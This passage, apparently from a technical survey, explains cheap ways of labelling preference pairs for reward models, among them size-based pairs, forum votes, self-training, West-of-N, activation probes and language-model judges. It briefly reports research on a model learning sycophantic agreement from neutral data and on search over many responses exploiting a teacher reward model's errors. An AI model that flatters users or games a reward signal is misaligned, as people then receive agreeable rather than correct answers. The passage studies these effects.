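Five ranked answers form ten pairs, so this design could give up to 100,000 comparisons. Kim and colleagues kept fewer than 14,000. They report that the assumed order was often wrong for individual answers, because sampling from a language model is partly random, and that this noise made reward model training unstable.

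Two filters screened the pairs. The first, a set of simple rules, removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and kept a pair only if the chosen response was longer than the rejected one or longer than a minimum set slightly below the average length. Very short answers were often failed generations, so the length rule caught cases where the supposedly better model had produced almost nothing. The second filter was a reward model trained on about 20,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It kept a pair only if its own ranking agreed with the assumed one.

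The effect was large. Kim and colleagues tested their reward models on human comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF:

| Reward model or rule | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer response | 59.4% |
| ALMoST pairs without the simple rules | 55.5% |
| ALMoST pairs without the Stack Exchange filter | 63.3% |
| Stack Exchange pairs only | 63.7% |
| ALMoST pairs with both filters | 65.2% |
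| 11,738 human-labelled pairs | 65.2% |
| 43,835 human-labelled pairs | 71.8% |

Without the simple rules, the reward model was worse than always picking the longer response. With both filters, it matched a reward model trained on almost 12,000 human labels, but this result relied partly on votes by Stack Exchange users. Those votes alone were enough to train a reward model only 1.5 points less accurate.

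In a separate check, GPT-4 compared each of the differently prompted LLaMA models with another chatbot, Alpaca, 160 times. The top-ranked version won 77 of these comparisons. The 7B model won 12 with one standard example and 15 with five, and the 13B model won 17 with three. The differences among these three are too small to predict which of two individual answers is better, which is why the ranking was so noisy. Better examples also mattered more than size. A 7B model with the researchers' own examples won 52, while a 30B model with standard ones won only 39, so ranking by size alone would put that pair in the wrong order.

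In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed that even two weak models can provide useful pairs. They started from Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chatbots that uses large models to answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o to score the answers. The scoring alone costs about $10,000. They replaced the large models and the scoring with the rule that an answer from Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters is better than one from the version with 1.5 billion. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the pairs with DPO and tested it on 11 benchmarks.

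| Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The 3B model scored 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the model in training, so its answers would not have been much use as examples to copy. The model in training learned instead from the difference between the two Qwen models' answers. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. Correcting the labels with GPT-4o brought no overall benefit in this experiment.

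Geng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for a simplified classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and the closer it points to the correct direction, the more accurate it is. Training on pairs moves the student towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. Write α for the cosine of the angle between a model and the correct direction, with subscripts c for the teacher that supplies the chosen responses, r for the one that supplies the rejected ones and 0 for the student. Training with a suitable step size then helps if

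(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. If the errors point in random directions and there are many dimensions, the overlap is close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

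The assumption of random errors is the weak point. Language models learn from similar text, and models in one family also share much of their training, so their errors may well overlap. The proof shows that learning from two weaker teachers is possible, but it doesn't establish how often real models meet the condition.

The gap between the two models also has to be large enough. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of the seven Qwen 2.5 sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average score gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Preferring the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. The researchers suspect that this taught the student to avoid good answers, since both teachers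 were much stronger than the student. That explanation is specific to DPO, and the study did not train separate reward models.

The Allen Institute for AI used the size rule for its open language models, taking chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version (*Olmo 3*, 2025). For the models that reason before they answer, both Qwen models also wrote out their reasoning. The developers did not filter the rejected responses, because an incorrect one may provide a useful contrast. For the models that answer directly, they added pairs labelled by a language-model judge and reported that the two kinds of data had complementary benefits.

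Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) reported much less favourable results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took an existing dataset, in which a judge had ranked responses from several models, and regenerated all the responses with one large and one small model. They then trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with DPO on both versions. The original dataset raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the datasets from single model pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, also gained more from the original data.

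Curci and colleagues attribute this to the fixed habits of the two models, such as their formatting, which let the student distinguish chosen from rejected responses without regard to quality. Geng and colleagues showed that DPO can respond strongly to such habits. They trained a model on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold headings and the rejected one had two, and the number of headings it wrote per answer rose from 5.9 to 81. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports in its title that even a tendency to agree with users can spread through data unrelated to agreement.

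The original dataset in the comparison by Curci and colleagues used responses from more models than the single-pair datasets did, and it used a judge to label them. To separate these effects, they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark results and always preferred the response from the higher tier, without a judge. The average gain rose from 0.82 points with single pairs to 2.00 with tiers for Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen 2 1.5B. It rose less for Qwen 1.5 4B and fell slightly for Mistral 7B. Drawing responses from more models therefore helped most of the models trained on them, but the judged data still produced much larger gains.

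The reason the two studies disagree is unclear. Geng and colleagues matched the official preference data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with an average of 55.0 against 54.8, while the 1-billion-parameter version gained nothing on average in the newer study. The size of the student may matter, and so may the choice of teachers. The single pairs that Curci and colleagues tested did not include the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked well before. They did test Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B, the pair behind OLMo 3, though without written reasoning. A size rule that works for one student may therefore not work for another.

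### Votes, edits and tests

Some labels are by-products of other activities. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained preference models on answers from Stack Exchange and comments from Reddit, treating the text with more votes as the better one. They also used Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted. They then trained the models on a smaller set of human comparisons, and the preliminary training reduced how many of these the models needed. Kim and colleagues saw no such benefit from large-scale preliminary training in an early test for ALMoST, so they used only a small sample of Stack Exchange pairs.

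*WorldPM* (2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, applied the same approach at a much larger scale, using 15 million pairs from public forums and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The reward models got steadily better at spotting deceptively wrong responses as data and model size increased. On questions with objective answers, mainly the larger models improved, and tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend. Forum votes therefore seem to carry a good deal of information about correctness and much less about which style a particular group would prefer.

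An answer's vote count depends on how many people saw it, as well as on what share of them approved. Suppose 1,000 readers see an answer posted in the first hour and 5% vote for it, while only 200 see a better answer posted a week later and 10% vote for it. The earlier answer wins by 50 votes to 20. Comparing answers posted at about the same time reduces this problem but leaves fewer pairs. An edit shows that one editor preferred the new version. If the edit reversed vandalism, the new version is almost certainly better, but a change of wording may reflect only the editor's taste.

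A program can check answers to coding and mathematics problems. A developer samples several solutions to a problem, runs the tests and pairs one that passes with one that fails. The label measures whether a solution passes those tests, not whether the code is readable or the explanation clear. The tests also cannot rank two solutions that both pass.

The supply of pairs with one passing and one failing solution depends on how hard the problem is for the model. If each solution passes with probability p, two solutions get different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 but only 9.5% when p is 0.95. When p is 0.95, sampling eight solutions instead of two raises the chance of at least one pass and one failure to 34%.

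Tests can also miss mistakes. Suppose half of all solutions are correct and always pass, and 10% of the incorrect ones pass too. Then about 9% of the passing solutions are wrong. When one of these is paired with a failing solution, both are incorrect, and the label favours the one whose mistake the tests missed. Better tests reduce this error, so it is easier to deal with than errors that come from the tastes of a forum's users or from a small model happening to answer well.

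### When the label is wrong for a particular pair

All these labels rest on a tendency. Helpful instructions, larger models and passing tests go with better responses on average, but luck can reverse the order in any single pair. Yang and colleagues analyse this in the appendix to their paper on contrasting prompts. They assume that the quality of responses varies around an average for each prompt, with a standard deviation of 1. If the averages for the positive and negative prompts differ by m, the label is correct with probability

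P(correct) = Φ(m / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 1 makes 76% of the labels correct, a difference of 2 makes 92% correct and a difference of 3 makes 98% correct.

Even with a difference of 3, the errors are very unevenly spread. Among the few pairs whose responses end up within 0.2 of each other in quality, only 57% of the labels are correct, so a label based on the production method contains almost no information about such a pair. The developer can't identify these pairs by their origin, because they come from the same two prompts as all the others.

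By this formula, the highest accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured, 74%, would correspond to a difference of only 0.9. The actual difference may have been larger, because the reward model they used as a reference also makes mistakes. If it is right on 80% of pairs and its errors are independent of the label errors, a measured accuracy of 74% implies that about 90% of the labels were correct. Under the same assumptions, the 54% measured for harmlessness at 7B implies that only 57% of those labels were correct.

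Random labelling errors do limited damage if they are rare, because the correct labels outweigh them, but errors that depend on the prompt are more serious. Suppose a large model gives better answers than a small one to 95% of questions but rambles when the question is very simple, so the small model's short reply is better for the remaining 5%. A rule that always prefers the large model's answer is then 95% accurate, but it is wrong about every simple question, and collecting more pairs from the same two models repeats the mistake. Someone who checks 100 random pairs would expect to find about five wrong labels, and could easily accept the dataset without noticing that all five concern simple questions.

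## Labels extended from a small set of human comparisons

A model trained on a modest number of human comparisons can be used to label further pairs. Researchers call this model the teacher, its labels pseudo-labels, and the model trained on them the student. Unlike labels based only on how the two responses were produced, pseudo-labels depend on the text of each pair and on human judgement, but the student can learn the teacher's mistakes.

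### Self-training

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs with human labels and 100,000 without. Self-training then has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on the 10,000 labelled pairs.
2. Use it to predict which response is better in each of the other pairs, and with what probability.
3. Keep the pairs where this probability exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, and label the predicted winner as chosen.
4. Train a student on the human labels and the kept pairs together.

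The student can then act as the teacher for another round.

The pseudo-labels contain no new information about what people prefer, so it is not obvious why training on them should help. Suppose the teacher gives response A a 90% chance of beating B, and the student starts with the same prediction. If the student trains on that 90% as its target, the pushes towards A and B cancel out and its prediction stays the same. Rounding the target up to "A is better" only makes the student more confident.

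The benefit of extending the labels has to come from the new texts. Suppose the teacher has learned that people like summaries that state the writer's question. In the new pairs, these summaries may also be the ones that get the names right. A student trained on these pairs can learn to reward both qualities, and can then rank two summaries that differ only in whether they get the names right. The same process can also do harm if summaries that state the question tend to be longer, because the student may then learn to reward length.

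The confidence threshold selects pairs that seem easy based on the teacher's predictions. For a Bradley-Terry teacher, 80% confidence corresponds to a score gap of 1.4, and 99% to a gap of 4.6. Developers can discard the remaining pairs or send some to people for labelling. The RLTHF method does the latter, using its teacher to help select the pairs.

### Confidence thresholds for robots and chatbots

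Robotics researchers used this approach before it reached language models. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, trained simulated robots on comparisons between short clips of behaviour. A program that knew the true reward acted as the annotator and labelled the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. The teacher model labelled randomly drawn pairs if its confidence exceeded 99% or, in some tasks, 99.9%. The researchers also shortened both clips in a pair and kept the label, assuming that a slightly shorter clip would not change anyone's preference.

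In a task where a robot arm opens a window, 400 labels were enough for SURF to match a robot trained on the true reward, while the method it extends needed 2,500. In a walking task with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and shortened clips each helped, and worked best together. SURF's advantage was largest when labels were scarcest. Lowering the threshold to 95% made the results worse. The program that supplied the labels never made a mistake, so the experiments do not show how well SURF works with inconsistent human labels.

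*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to language models under the name SSRM. The researchers took 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. They trained Gemma 2B on a quarter of the labels and Llama 3 8B on a sixteenth. In each of three rounds, they used the model to label the other pairs, kept those with a confidence of at least 80%, and trained the model again from its original weights. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response.

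| Training data | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial labels only | 52.4% | 68.8% |
| After round 1 | 55.3% | 79.0% |
| After round 2 | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| After round 3 | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| All 700,000 labels | 65.8% | 86.2% |

For Llama, 43,750 labels and three rounds of self-training came within 2 points of the result with all the labels. He et al. also trained Llama on a quarter of the labels without self-training, and it reached 83.7%. This suggests that self-training had about the same effect as adding 131,000 labels, not the full 656,250 that were left out. At $1.30 each, 131,000 labels would cost about $170,000 if people supplied them all, but some of the datasets, such as UltraFeedback, were originally labelled by machine.

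By the third round, Llama's training set contained about 308,000 pseudo-labelled pairs, so more than half of the unlabelled pairs had not reached the threshold. The model trained on every label was only slightly better, which suggests that the left-out pairs added little on this benchmark.

Gemma's results show how a weak teacher limits the method. After training on its initial labels, it chose correctly in only 31% of the safety pairs, which is worse than guessing. Self-training raised this to 54%, compared with 62% when it was trained on all the labels. On difficult chat questions, its accuracy stayed at about 36%, and training on all the labels raised it only to 37.5%. He and colleagues attribute this to length, because the ordinary chat category favours longer responses and the difficult one favours shorter responses. They suggest that a small model cannot easily learn both preferences.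 Llama improved from 41% to 59% on the difficult questions.

A confidence threshold is useful only if more confident predictions tend to be more accurate. Gemma's initial predictions were mostly close to 50% and were underconfident. After three rounds, its predictions were more confident and matched the true labels more closely. A policy trained with DPO on labels from the improved Gemma model scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with answers graded by GPT-4, compared with 1.76 for a policy trained on labels from the initial model.

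### The best and worst of 64 responses

SSRM selects existing pairs that look easy, while *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) creates easy pairs. It samples N responses to a prompt from the policy, uses the teacher to find the best and the worst, and labels the best as chosen.

The main experiments used N = 64 responses per prompt. The teacher model read two responses together and predicted the winner. Comparing every response with every other would take 2,016 comparisons per prompt, so the researchers used a knockout tournament. After 32 first-round matches, they compared the winners with one another to find the best response and the losers to find the worst, for a total of 94 comparisons. The student scored each response separately, as reinforcement learning requires, and trained on equal numbers of human-labelled and best-against-worst pairs.

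Pace and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the teacher on half of the human comparisons and took new prompts from the other half. To measure how well a student selected summaries, they had it pick the best of 64. A separate model, trained on other human comparisons, then compared that summary with a single one from the policy.

| Student's training data | Agreement with people | Win rate of selected summaries |
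|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus two random responses labelled by the teacher | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus the best response against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus the best response against the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training, with no selection of pairs, did slightly worse than using the human labels alone. The best-against-worst pairs improved both measures.

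The student's 72.5% matches its teacher's accuracy. Models that read both responses together can be more accurate than models that score each one separately, so part of the gain probably came from passing this advantage on to the student. In a further test, a teacher that read both responses together produced larger gains than one that scored them separately.

Pace and colleagues cite an earlier finding that doubling the human data raises a reward model's accuracy by about 1%, and report a gain of up to 2.3% from West-of-N. The 2.3% is a relative gain. On the Reddit test, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, or 2.3% of 70.9, which is still at least comparable to the gain from doubling the human data. GPT-4 also preferred the policy trained with West-of-N to the one trained with all the human comparisons.

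The two datasets also contain different responses, so this result does not show that a machine label is more useful than a human label on the same pair. The human comparisons mostly involve summaries that the policy would be very unlikely to write, while the West-of-N pairs were sampled from the policy itself. The experiments do not include a direct test, in which people would label either the West-of-N pairs or a random sample of pairs from the same policy.

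### Cleaner labels or more relevant responses

Pairing the responses that the teacher ranks highest and lowest should make the labels much more accurate. Suppose that response quality and the teacher's errors both follow normal distributions, and that the teacher ranks 72.5% of random pairs correctly. It would then correctly rank about 88% of pairs that match its highest-ranked of 64 responses with a random one, and more than 99% of pairs that match its highest-ranked with its lowest-ranked. When Pace and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the real pairs, accuracy rose with the number of responses (N) and eventually exceeded that of the human labels that annotators had given with high confidence.

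On-policy responses did not help without clean labels. The two-response version also used summaries from the policy, but its labels were noisier, and the student got slightly worse. Removing the West-of-N pairs with the lowest teacher confidence improved the student further. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by contrast, removing uncertain human labels did harm, perhaps because those labels still add evidence, while an uncertain label from the teacher only repeats a weak prediction.

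The choice of responses also seems to matter. Removing the responses that the policy was least likely to write made the student better at selecting good summaries, although it raised the student's agreement with people less than the confidence filter did. The researchers also repeated the procedure with responses from the policy after reinforcement learning. The student's advantage on the old human comparisons shrank, but the student became clearly better at picking the best of 64 new summaries. Accuracy on old comparisons can therefore understate the benefit of on-policy pairs.

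More accurate labels do not fully explain the results either. Pairs of the best response and a random one should have more accurate labels than random pairs, but the student trained on them had 0.7 points lower agreement with people, a difference that may be due to chance.

The teacher may also judge on-policy responses less well, because it learned from other models' text. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of unfamiliar responses on reward models for individual users, with simulated users and 20% of the labels deliberately reversed. Adding pseudo-labelled responses from the same six language models as the human-style comparisons raised accuracy by 3.2 points. The gain was only 0.7 points when all the added responses came from two other models.

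### What the West-of-N theorem guarantees

Pace and colleagues support their method with a theorem. Suppose that, for any prompt and pair of responses, the teacher's predicted probability that people prefer one response to the other is within ε of the true probability. Then, as N grows without limit, the label on the best-against-worst pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. For example, if the teacher is never off by more than 5 percentage points, at least 90% of the labels are correct.

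The proof is short. The selected pair has the highest predicted probability of all pairs, so for any other pair

P*(selected) ≥ P(selected) − ε ≥ P(other) − ε ≥ P*(other) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the teacher's error, and the middle step uses the way the method selects pairs. The proof then chooses the other pair to have a true probability of 1, which gives 1 − 2ε.

This last step relies on an assumption the theorem does not state, that the policy can produce a pair for which people are certain, or arbitrarily close to certain, which answer is better. This fails for some prompts. If the policy answers a simple question in nearly the same way every time, people may split 60 to 40 even between its best and worst answers. The proof can guarantee at most the highest true probability among the available pairs, minus 2ε. If that probability is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the guarantee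 is 70%, rather than the 80% it would be if people were certain.

The requirement of unlimited N is less serious, because the same chain of inequalities holds for any finite set of responses, provided the "other pair" comes from that set. With 64 responses, the guarantee depends on the clearest pair among those 64, and adding more responses cannot make the clearest pair less clear.

The limit on the teacher's error is much harder to satisfy, because it has to hold for every pair. A teacher that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong on some pairs. If it gives a response a 95% chance of winning when the true chance is 5%, ε is at least 0.9 and the guarantee falls below zero. ε has to be less than 0.25 even to guarantee that labels are right more often than wrong.

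Suppose a teacher ranks ordinary summaries perfectly but gives its highest scores to summaries with a dramatic invented detail, which people like least. If 1% of the policy's summaries contain such a detail, about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such summary, so the teacher ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly. But a set of 64 summaries has a 47% chance of including at least one with an invented detail, which the teacher will score highest, so almost half of the West-of-N labels are wrong. With 256 summaries, the share rises to 92%.

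A confidence filter would make this worse in this example, because the teacher is most confident about these pairs. Searching through many responses for a high score also finds the teacher's mistakes. Reward over-optimisation arises in the same way when a policy trains against a reward model. Pace and colleagues saw no such decline with up to 64 responses. To find out whether a decline happens with another teacher, a developer would need people to check the selected pairs. In the example, they would find about 47 errors in 100 selected pairs, compared with about two in 100 random pairs.

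### Simple rules calibrated on human labels

Simple rules can take the place of a language model as the teacher. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, combined rules that each vote for one response or abstain. The rules considered length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, sentiment, how many numbers appeared and whether certain phrases were present. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, they added lists of offensive and harmful words. They used a small labelled set to choose and check the rules, and a statistical model called Snorkel to combine the votes into a probability.

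On HH-RLHF, the rule that prefers the longer response labelled 89% of pairs and matched the human choice on 52% of those. The rule against offensive words matched it on 60% of the pairs it labelled, but it labelled only 1.3% of pairs. Together, the rules matched the human choice on 53% of the remaining comparisons. On a dataset of human judgements of MT-Bench answers, their combined accuracy was 68%, and the length rule alone was right on 70% of the pairs it labelled.

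Hauptvogel and colleagues then added the automatic labels to the original ones and trained reward models, trying several confidence thresholds for each dataset. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and can be read much like accuracy here.

| Dataset and number of original labels | Original labels only | Best mixture | All automatic labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 52.1 |
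| HH-RLHF, 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 51.7 |
| UltraFeedback with recalculated scores, 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| MT-Bench, 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 76.0 |

On HH-RLHF, the rules slightly helped a reward model trained with very few human labels and harmed one trained with more. The thresholds did not solve the problem, because the combined model was badly overconfident. In one experiment, it assigned a confidence of at least 90% to nearly half of the HH-RLHF pairs. If those confidence figures had been accurate, the rules would have been right on about 70% of all pairs, but they were right on only 53%.

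The MT-Bench result looks much better, but it is less certain. The test had only 386 pairs, and 78.2 is the best score among 13 mixtures. The others scored as low as 71.7, with no clear trend. The researchers also generated new responses to label for this dataset, so the reward models saw more varied text. Since length alone predicts most of the human choices in this dataset, the extra labels may mainly have taught the reward model to prefer longer responses.

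Rules of this kind can't detect whether an answer is correct. For a question in HH-RLHF about when Nebraska joined the union, the combined rules ranked the response "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867".

### Labels read from a model's activations

A language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, contain useful information that simple rules miss. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used these activations to extend 500 human labels to 50,000 pairs. They ran a language model on each prompt and response and recorded activations from layers just past the middle. They then trained a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. In each new pair, they labelled the response with the higher probability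 as chosen. Training the probe took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

The probes were right on 58% to 62% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 60% to 63% in UltraFeedback and 75% to 80% in Nectar, another preference dataset. The HH-RLHF result left considerable room for improvement, although Galatolo and Beloucif argue that it is close to the human ceiling because two annotators agree on only about 63% of these pairs. A model can match individual labels more often than two annotators match each other. If every pair split annotators in the same proportion, 63% agreement would mean that about 75% of them favoured the more popular response, so a model that always picked that response would match about 75% of individual labels. Kim and colleagues' reward model, trained on 43,835 human labels, reached 71.8% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

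To test whether the extra labels were useful, the researchers trained one policy with DPO on the 500 human-labelled pairs and another on the 50,000 probe-labelled pairs. A language model compared their answers to 500 HH-RLHF prompts:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Probe labels better | Tie | 500 human labels better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34% | 36% | 30% |
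| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 29% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 47% | 24% | 29% |

Only the advantages for Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B are too large to be explained by chance. The probe labels stopped being better once the other policy had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, so in this test the probe saved between 500 and 2,000 labels, or $650 to $2,600 at $1.30 each.

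The paper's claim of needing 100 times fewer labels relies on other training methods, especially IPO, a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting. With IPO, policies trained on probe labels often beat policies trained on 50,000 original labels. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO policies trained on random labels beat those trained on probe labels in nearly every case. More accurate labels seem to have made the policies worse, which suggests instead a problem with the IPO training itself. In a small human evaluation, people preferred the probe-labelled IPO policy to the one trained on 50,000 original labels in 76% of comparisons, but this doesn't show whether the training made good use of the original labels.

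Filtering by confidence barely helped here, unlike in SSRM and West-of-N. It removed many pairs for a very small gain in accuracy. The probe was better at comparing two responses than at estimating how likely each was to be chosen. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, its mistakes were concentrated among responses of similar length.

The method may be most useful for preferences that general-purpose models do not reflect. In PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, model activations separated chosen from rejected responses much more clearly before alignment training than after it. A probe on a model from before alignment training could therefore label new comparisons according to a particular group's preferences rather than those of a typical chatbot. Galatolo and Beloucif tried this with 500 labels from young adults in Africa. In six of eight tests, the resulting policies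 produced answers closer to the group's chosen responses than policies trained on all of the group's labels did, though similarity in wording is only a rough measure of preference.

### Labelling responses one at a time

Some developers have a large collection of responses but no second response to compare each one with. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) labels each response as good if its reward exceeds a threshold learned from labelled pairs, and as bad otherwise. This requires scores to be comparable across prompts, which ordinary reward model training does not ensure.

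A reward model might score the chosen and rejected responses at 101 and 100 for one prompt, and at 1 and 0 for another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold between 1 and 100 would label both responses to the first prompt as good and both responses to the second as bad. Xu and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. In this example, perfect centring would give scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts, and a threshold of zero would label all four responses correctly.

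They tested the penalty on reward models for individual users, from whom even a few dozen labels may be hard to obtain. Adding pseudo-labels without the penalty lowered accuracy for users in the training set by 2.9 to 6.5 points on HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, and on Reddit summaries. With the penalty, the pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

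## Labels from a language-model judge and when to trust them

Developers can also ask an existing language model which of two responses is better. This model, called the judge, needs no preference training, costs about a cent per pair and can follow written criteria. Its labels differ from people's often enough that many developers keep only the judge's labels that pass a reliability test.

### From a prompt to a label

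In their comparison of human and machine labels, Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023, as the judge. Their prompt had four parts:

1. Instructions, which either simply asked which response was better or went into as much detail as the guidelines for human annotators.
2. Some worked examples, which were optional.
3. The text and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2.
4. A closing phrase, "Preferred Response=", for the model to complete.

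The researchers read off the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next word, rather than having it write out its answer, and rescaled them to add up to 100%. If the model gives "1" 0.48 and "2" 0.12, with the rest going to other words, the label is 80% for the first response and 20% for the second. A reward model can train on these percentages directly.

The judge can also generate reasoning before its answer. The researchers first replaced the prompt's closing phrase with a request to consider each summary's coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality and explain which was better. They then added the model's explanation to the prompt, restored the closing phrase and read the two probabilities as before.

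The order of the responses affects the judge's answer, a problem known as position bias. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position again in 18% of pairs, and so picked a different summary. The smallest model did so in 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always favoured the first summary and the smallest nearly always the second. The researchers therefore queried the judge twice per pair, once in each order, and averaged the probabilities.

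Averaging a judge's probabilities over both response orders can stop a constant position bias from changing which response wins. Suppose the judge favours response A by d, measured in log-odds, and whichever response comes first by b. It gives A a probability of σ(d + b) when A comes first and σ(d − b) when A comes second. The average is above 50% exactly when d is positive, however large b is. With d = 1 and b = 2, the two probabilities are 95% and 27%, and the average is 61%. An unbiased judge would have given A 73%, so averaging picks the same response but understates the judge's confidence.

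### How often judges agree with people

The table shows how often the largest PaLM 2 model matched human labels, and how often reward models trained on each kind of label did so on separate test pairs.

| | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the simplest prompt | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Judge with the best prompt | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Reward model trained on the judge's labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
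| Reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |

The prompt's wording made little difference, but adding eight worked examples lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Model size mattered much more. With the same kind of prompt, the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs.

Lee and colleagues compare the judge's 78% for summaries with the 73% to 77% agreement between human annotators on the same dataset. The comparison favours the judge because they tested it only on pairs where the annotator was highly confident, while the human figure is for the dataset in general.

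The policies differed less than the reward models. People preferred summaries from the policy trained with the judge's labels to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained with human labels. For helpfulness, the figures were 63% and 64%. People rated 88% of responses harmless when the policy was trained with the judge's labels, and 76% when it was trained with human labels. For summaries, training on both kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

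More recent judges still disagree with people fairly often. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, September 2026) compared three judges with human preferences between grammar-corrected sentences. GPT-4.1-mini matched the human choice on 76.0% of pairs, Grok 4.3 on 75.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 80.5%. These figures are close to PaLM 2's result on summaries, but the tasks are too different to show whether judges have improved. People also disagree with one another about many of these corrections, so a mismatch does not always mean that the judge is wrong.

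### Swapping the order

The two queries can also be used to filter out pairs where the judge's choice changes with the order. In the simple model above, the judge picks the same response in both orders only if its lean towards that response is larger than its position bias. The filter therefore removes labels that depend on the order, along with many pairs where the judge leans only slightly towards one response.

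*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) applied this filter to mostly Chinese conversations. The judge, Baidu's Ernie Bot, compared each pair on one quality at a time, such as empathy in role-play, and Quan kept only the labels that stayed the same after the swap. For role-play, a reward model trained on human rankings had levelled off at 56% accuracy on human-labelled test pairs. Quan then trained six components, each on the judge's labels for one quality, and combined them using further human rankings, which raised accuracy to 68%. Quan changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the filter contributed.

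Swapping the order of the two responses can't reveal a preference unrelated to position. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response makes the same choice in both orders, so it passes the test on every pair.

### Panels of judges and score gaps

Using several judges can reduce labelling errors if the judges make different mistakes. Ryu and colleagues had their three judges label each pair of corrections and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. They then trained a reward model on the remaining 2,400 pairs.

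To check the filter, four people judged 50 pairs on which the language-model judges had all agreed and 50 on which they had split two to one. The researchers counted a human consensus when at least three of the four people agreed.

| | Unanimous judges | Split judges |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a human consensus | 31 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Judges' label matched the consensus | 24 of 31 (77.4%) | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

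People reached a consensus more often on pairs where the judges were unanimous than on pairs where the judges split, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, because there were so few pairs. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 89% for unanimous labels and from 36% to 77% for split ones. People failed to reach a consensus on 19 of the 50 unanimous pairs, so agreement among judges does not show that a comparison is easy.

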